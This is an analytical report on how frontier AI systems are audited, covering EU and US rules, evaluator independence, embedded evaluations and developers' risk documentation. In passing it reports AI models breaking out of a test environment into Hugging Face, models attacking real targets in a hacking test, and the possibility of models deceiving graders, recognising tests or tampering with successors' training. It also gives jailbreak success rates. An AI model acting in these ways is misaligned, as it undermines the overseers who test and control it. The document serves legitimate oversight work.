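The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through procurement. When judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the draft weaker than the European Medicines Agency's rules for experts, which cover drug industry employment over the previous three years. The draft also did not require experts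 to declare their interests, but the Commission added that requirement to the final version.

Uuk also asked for a published summary of each evaluation, since the draft contained no duty to publish anything. Another request was for explicit access to versions of a model without its safeguards, because testing only the released version can fail to show what the model is able to do. The final rules do not explicitly mention such versions, but the right to the same access as employees arguably covers them.

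These inspections are much less regular than an audit, because the AI Office decides when to open one and may never examine a given model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Officials also need to know what to inspect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

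The obligations that inspectors can check include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties are broad, so compliance depends largely on which measures inspectors accept as adequate.

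The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring tools, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, the vendor of a hiring tool will normally assess its own compliance. New York City, by contrast, already requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain hiring tools.

### Yearly platform audits under the Digital Services Act

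The EU has more experience with audits of large online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the biggest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover much more than AI, but they include the recommendation systems that decide what people see, advertising archives and the handling of illegal content.

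The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The platform publishes the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. Auditors may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

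Platforms published the first reports in November 2024, and large accounting firms had done most of the audits. The overall opinions are hard to compare because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. One platform could fail on a minor reporting duty and another on the protection of children, and both would get a negative opinion. The separate conclusions on each duty are far more informative.

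The first round also showed that auditors had too few criteria to check against. The Act uses words such as "reasonable", "proportionate" and "diligent", and auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks to decide what these meant. They could fairly easily check whether an advertising archive contained the required fields. But the Act also obliges platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or elections. For this duty, auditors mostly examined whether a platform had done and documented the assessment, and seldom measured whether it had reduced the harm. They declined to give an opinion on several duties that the Commission was already investigating.

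The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It did not need an auditor to find the violation, since it had sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports came out. The audits may still push platforms to fix smaller problems, and they give regulators a yearly record to question.

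### What a standard certifies

Where laws leave terms undefined, auditors often turn to standards. The best-known AI standards come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, and from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, carry out internal audits and correct problems. The standard also lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A certification body reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow the procedures in practice. If the organisation passes, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

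Two companion standards were published in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, such as when to do one, whom to consider and what to record. Organisations cannot be certified against it because it contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the AI expertise their auditors need. It does not add any test of the AI systems themselves.

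None of these certificates measures what a model does. Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening program with an impact ratio of 0.70 applies for a 42001 certificate. The certification auditor finds that the vendor tests for bias every quarter, names someone to review the results and keeps good records. The vendor could get the certificate without raising the ratio, provided it has assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting or treating it. Another vendor with a ratio of 0.95 could fail because it has no written procedures.

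The certificate is still useful, because the second vendor might not notice if an update pushed its ratio down to 0.70. But an employer that wants to know how the program treats applicants needs the ratio itself, for the version and jobs in question. The same limit applies to general-purpose models. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate, which is evidence about how the company manages AI, but not about how often Claude can be talked into helping with a cyberattack.

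NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups good practice under four headings: "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Under "measure", organisations are supposed to choose suitable metrics and test their systems, but NIST sets no pass mark and offers no official certificate. Two companies could therefore follow the framework carefully and accept very different levels of risk. The Transparency Coalition says that state lawmakers are using the framework as a baseline for binding rules. NIST is currently updating it.

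A testing standard would deal more directly with the AI system itself. In July 2025 NIST published an outline for one, covering the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. The outline is part of NIST's "zero drafts" project, in which the agency writes an early text with public comment and passes it to standards bodies to develop. A shared method would make it easier to compare auditors' results and to see when someone had skipped steps. Lawmakers, regulators or the companies themselves would still have to decide which results are good enough.

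## Access, independence and the right to publish

The organization being audited usually holds most of the evidence auditors need. EU inspectors can demand it by law, but almost everyone else has to negotiate for it. The agreement they sign before testing begins determines what they can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with black-box access to the CV-screening program could send it 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name (this example is also invented). If both CVs in every pair get the same score, the auditor may conclude that the program treats men and women alike. But the program might lower the score of any CV that mentions a women's football team, and perhaps none of the test CVs mentioned one. An auditor with white-box access could look up how much weight the program gives each phrase and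 find the penalty.

Black-box tests can't easily show whether a chat assistant is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. If it turns down every request for attack code, an auditor may conclude that it can't write any, when a filter is blocking the answers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter and get the code. To tell the difference, the auditor needs a version without the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, reports that developers have given outside testers access to such versions. An auditor with the weights could also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't show by default.

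Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can inspect them without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, that METR did without the company's involvement. But weights are only the end product of training. Training records could show that a model began deceiving its graders halfway through, and that the developer trained the habit out without finding the cause, so the next model might pick it up too. An auditor who has only the finished model may find no sign of deception and conclude that the developer's training methods are safe. Training data can also reveal that a model did well on a biology test because it had already seen the answers.

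An auditor with access to a company's internal documents can check how the company has summarised its own evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR, which reviewed the report with access to non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone with only the published summary would probably have accepted the count as accurate.

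Documents record only what the company knows, though. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An auditor who had read only the documentation could have concluded that they did not exist.

Staff can tell an auditor when records make a developer's practices look better than they are. For example, a log might show that every alert from a monitoring system was closed within a day, which suggests that people review the alerts promptly. An engineer might then explain that a script closes them all overnight. The engineer could be mistaken, so the auditor would still want to see the script.

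Working in the company's offices doesn't guarantee any of this access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

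### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised similar access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge at length and then attacks it.

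Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive material but cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

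Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions with as much evidence as they can. Readers must take part of the argument on trust, so the evaluators' independence matters more than in an audit that anyone could repeat.

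OpenAI had invited outsiders to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, mostly for particular abilities. On 16 November, it announced pilots with four organisations, each covering its own subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's |
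| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
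| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. By Zhao's argument, Apollo can support the claim about internal use only with evidence that no attempt went unrecorded.

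METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring. The main audience for Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation than to an audit, although Goodfire will publish findings too.

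Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the organisations chosen, but says none of this amounts to the access that Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce agrees about its own pilot, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

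### What the contract settles

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the six-week pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same right to keep out a harsh critic. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give reasons whenever they refuse an evaluator information, and the same rule would be useful when they refuse staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

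A company with a right of redaction can remove parts of a report but cannot stop its publication, as it could with a veto. The difference matters less when the company can remove most of the evidence but leave the conclusion in, as Anthropic did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to tell readers that this had happened. In its earlier report on four companies, by contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such statements how much is missing, but they still cannot examine the missing evidence.

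The grounds for redaction therefore need careful wording. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, called for stricter limits in an open letter on 18 September. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would limit how long companies have to request redactions, and would allow requests only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

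Apollo cannot publish something only because an employee said it. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing. This protects the company from rumours, and Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This rule could do more damage than the first, because people with bad news about their employer may decide not to contact Apollo, although OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

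Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results. If the released models do well, readers will learn little about the newer ones that OpenAI's staff may be using. Assuming that those are equally safe would be another abstraction error. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The same committee is the final step in the dispute process. Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body.

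Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Granting this right should burden a company less than opening another database. It is valuable to readers because an evaluator who saw only three of ten relevant systems can say so, and nobody will mistake the report for a check of all ten.

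### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so the evaluators have largely written their own rules. METR included the checklist in its report on four companies, and Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

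Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The clause doesn't mention competitors, so an evaluator that OpenAI controlled could still meet this condition when testing Anthropic's Claude, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Its third question covers ownership, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so if it has kept the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose this when assessing OpenAI under AEF-1, but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines.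 A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

The fifth question asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. That wording leaves out people who have just left the company and people it may be about to hire. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. An evaluator involved in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the fifth question. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so readers could find out about them, but not from the answer to this question.

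Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard is too lenient about family ties and friendships and cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. A look-back period and a question about job offers would easily fix the employment gap. The hope of another invitation is harder to address because nearly every evaluator who wants to continue the work has it, and a form cannot remove it.

The Forum's September letter goes further in some respects. It recommends that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and that each company use several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. It also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, and get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. More than 100 people signed the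 letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of organisations that do this work, such as METR and Transluce. OpenAI's pilots involve several organisations and give Transluce a route to the board, but they provide much less access than the letter recommends.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to Gyges, an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and METR might have to step aside under the same rules.

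Scholars of financial regulation use the term "cultural capture" for a related problem, in which supervisors come to see the world as the people they supervise do, even without bribes or job offers. Six evaluators who share an office and friends with Anthropic's researchers could start to find the same arguments convincing and the same worries far-fetched, and a conflict-of-interest form would not show it.

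METR's published work offers some evidence against a simple version of this charge. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. But METR also agreed with that conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged later, so the review cannot settle whether the two organizations share a blind spot. Evaluators from a different background, with the same access, would provide a better test.

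The argument about authority is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers as precedents, but those inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission. Evaluators who know that a company could end their access are likely to be somewhat cautious, even if it never threatens to do so.

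*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a question of who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. It proposes written access terms that last several years and specify how renewal works. These terms would protect an evaluator from losing access after one negative report, and they could be adopted before any law requires them. The paper applies its questions to Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents. Access came through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether it could be renewed.

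Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) responds to doubts about embedding by describing what outsiders miss when they test only a final checkpoint, shortly before release. Like METR, Apollo stresses that companies use models internally before release. During that time, a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

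Apollo does embedded evaluations, so it benefits from this argument, but the incident supports the argument because a check at public launch would have come too late. Apollo shows that outsiders need to see the development process. Gyges could accept that and still object to outsiders who are friends with the developers and can lose their access at any time. A legal right of access would answer the objection about losing access, and a wider choice of evaluators would help with the one about friendship.

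### Who pays

In the simplest model, the audited company pays, as large platforms do in the EU. Illinois and the EU ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor paid a fixed fee can still hope for repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year, including $2 million from one developer. If it writes a harsh report, it could lose that developer as a client and 40% of its income the following year, even though its fee for the report was fixed.

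METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot. But AI developers have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and desks. Evaluators need this kind of support to do the work, though they can't use it to pay salaries.

Evaluators that refuse fees need donors. An article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient for the amount of testing required. Donors can also have conflicts of interest, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of their stakes in AI companies. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic could fund an evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic without readers of the evaluation learning about that stake.

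The Tech Policy Press article proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. If six companies contributed equally and one left over a bad report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, far less than the 40% in the earlier example. But all six might prefer lenient evaluators, and under the proposal the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would get the fund started. Who distributes the money could matter more than who contributes it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates collecting funds from distributing them, and treats selecting qualified evaluators as a further step.

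In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle funding and accreditation. The Federation objects that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. This is an overstatement, since METR has tested some released models without being asked, but it is true of most work that requires access to a company's internal systems.

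Governments can also pay, as the EU does for inspections under the AI Act. Developers then cannot control the inspectors' income, and the law guarantees access. Public budgets limit this approach, and the AI Office's evaluation unit started out small.

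## How developers record risks and safeguards

After agreeing on access, an auditor usually starts by reading the developer's existing documents. A developer may describe one risk in four or five documents, written months apart for different readers. The auditor has to piece together who identified the risk, how serious they thought it was, what they did about it, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer applies its safeguards.

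### Following one risk

One risk is that a model helps someone with modest training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has published enough about this risk to show each step of how a developer records risks and safeguards.

The first step is to identify the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes AI systems that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. This is a good entry because it specifies who might do the harm, what help they would get and how bad the result could be. Testers given an entry that just read "biosecurity" would not know what to measure.

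Developers next estimate the risk without safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, covers red-teaming by experts, two trials of how much the model improves people's work on biological tasks, and automated tests. A good entry states how many people took part, how similar people performed without the model, which version was tested, and that the safeguards were off.

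The developer then compares the estimate with a threshold. Anthropic's policy describes its threshold for this risk in words, without a number. The company says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have to judge. They concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed this one, according to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*. A good entry names whoever made the decision and puts the result next to the threshold's wording at the time, because that wording can change quickly. Anthropic's list of versions and the current policy show that five versions took effect between February and July 2026, and the fourth rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.

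Crossing the threshold calls for safeguards, which here include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones), checks on trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. The entry should specify which traffic each safeguard covers, because a statement like "classifiers block dangerous requests" may be accurate for ordinary customers but not for everyone who uses the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been blocking anything on traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved roughly 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged.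 Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The developer also has to test again with the safeguards on, preferably using the same attacks as before. When Anthropic tested its first "constitutional classifiers" in January 2025, it used 10,000 AI-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The jailbreaks worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The company has since promised that its protections will include classifiers at least as robust as those, so the early version is a baseline for later tests.

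A retest entry has to make clear what the testers attacked. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system.

Finally, the developer states the residual risk. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", according to hugobowne. A rating like this is much more useful if the developer also states the ways harm could still happen, how confident it is, and what would change its mind.

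Developers should also make clear whether a rating refers to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk that the developer's models pose. Marginal risk takes into account what other companies' models already make possible, so a developer could call its marginal risk small even when its absolute risk is large. Under Anthropic's policy, risk reports must give the absolute risk for each threat. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs the approval of the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, in addition to the chief executive's.

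All of this can fit in one row of a risk register. The developer and figures here are invented.

| Risk | Estimate without safeguards | Threshold | Safeguard and coverage | Retest | Residual risk | Owner and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 of a chat assistant helps someone with a science degree plan an attack with a known biological agent | 40 volunteers using the model made a median of 4 serious errors in their plans; 40 using web search alone made 9 (March 2027) | A median of 5 errors or fewer; crossed | Classifier on all public, staff and contractor traffic; 30 vetted laboratories are exempt | Outside testers made 1,000 attempts; 410 succeeded without the classifier and 12 with it (April 2027) | Low, with moderate confidence; new jailbreaks, misuse by an exempt laboratory and stolen weights remain possible | Head of safeguards; review by October 2027, or after any jailbreak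 that works on most requests |

An auditor can check each cell separately, for example by comparing the list of exempt laboratories with the accounts that actually bypass the classifier. The developer has good reason to claim only moderate confidence, because the trial measured written plans and the developer doesn't know how many volunteers could have carried one out.

### Which document does what

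Developers rarely publish a whole register. They spread the information across several kinds of document.

The model card is the oldest of these records. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when a typical model did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. The one- to two-page card covered the model's intended uses, data, performance and limitations. Above all, they wanted developers to report results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a high error rate for, say, older women. A buyer could then judge whether the model suited a particular job.

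This is harder for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list everything people will do with it. Anthropic's Transparency Hub still uses the short format. Its table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives the release date, the kinds of input and output, and an outline of how the company trained the model. Readers have to go to the system card to learn about the model's capabilities.

The system card is the best source of test results for one version, but the reasoning behind a risk rating may be in another document. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it now rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", and refers readers to the August risk report for the explanation.

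The safety framework contains the thresholds and the promised safeguards, so it often gives an auditor the criterion. For each threshold, Anthropic's framework lists the measures the company plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has unconditionally promised only the measures it plans to take itself, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. An auditor who used the industry recommendations as the criterion could therefore fault Anthropic for breaking promises it hadn't made.

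Frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, although the company restricted access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies will follow their thresholds strictly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a company would rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crossed it, but would also act on an obviously dangerous model that technically had not. Auditors can check compliance with a written threshold much more easily than they can assess the judgment of the people who make exceptions to it.

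A risk report draws on all of these documents. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. If a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis between reports. It also promises either to keep its safeguards as the latest report describes them or to record noteworthy changes. An auditor can therefore check each report's claims during the following period.

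Use-case risk cards are for people who deploy a model. The retailer with the CV-screening program could fill one in for shop-floor hiring, stating who the program might disadvantage and how, who can overrule a score, and how an applicant can complain. It would need another card if it also used the model to answer customers' questions. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues proposed a similar form in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023). Each of their cards describes one kind of harm and the people it could affect, with sample prompts and outputs that demonstrate the harm. Organisations can share these cards and choose the ones that apply to them.

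### What developers now have to disclose

Developers began publishing most of these documents voluntarily, but California has required some of them since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is the most detailed guide to meeting compulsory duties under the AI Act.

| | What the developer discloses | To whom | What it may redact | Cost of a false statement |
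|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | The public; the summaries on internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
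| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and transparency reports, much as in California; a disclosure statement from large developers | The public; the statement goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | A model report on the model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | No penalty in the Code itself; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

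The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) imposes basic duties on anyone who trains a model above the same computing threshold as in Illinois. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less only have to publish simple facts, such as a new model's release date, languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also write, publish and follow a framework, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists both of these reporting items among the law's main requirements.

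A developer can put this information in its system card, so a misleading claim about catastrophic risk there can break the law. California makes the same good-faith exception as Illinois. It would probably protect a company that honestly underestimates a risk after sensible tests, but it would not protect one that hid a bad result. As in Illinois, a developer has to justify its redactions. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an auditor who later gets access can compare the two.

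California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. That framework may be a different document from the developer's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, says it uses separate compliance documents where a law's requirements exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. An amendment lowered its maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general can sue over false statements, but private citizens can't, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The new office can also write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI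 Models* (2026), so the requirements may grow.

Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. Those that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for more raw evidence than the American laws do. A provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can see how the model behaved on ordinary test questions and not only on examples the company would choose to publish. The provider must also attach any reports by independent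 evaluators or explain why there are none.

The AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. It sets no separate penalty for a false model report, but such a report could be evidence that the provider failed to assess or reduce risks as the Act requires.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The fullest recent example of a risk report is the 186-page one Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. It covers February to July, with a "coverage date" of 15 July. Anthropic published it 30 days after that date, the longest gap its policy allows. The report may include events after the coverage date, but Anthropic does not promise a complete account of them.

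The report covers Anthropic's released models and two that it had not released. One of the unreleased models, called Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company had no plans to offer it to customers. The policy requires a report to cover an internal model if the model does large-scale research on its own, or if the company determines that it poses significantly more risk of certain kinds than earlier models.

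After a summary, Anthropic's report has chapters on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The weapons chapter treats known and novel weapons separately, so the report covers four threat models, or specific ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. For each, Anthropic describes the threat, the relevant AI models, what they can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from February followed a similar pattern but called the first threat "sabotage" instead of "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the two ratings are directly comparable only if the definitions match.

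Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It said its argument probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain, mainly because of a test AISI ran after the report's coverage date. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with the models' normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

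The risk from novel weapons stayed "low", with substantial uncertainty. According to the same blogger, the risk from known weapons rose after Anthropic discovered the gap in its classifiers, but to no higher than "low". The risk from automated research was also "low". The blogger says this rating was unchanged, but METR's review of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low".

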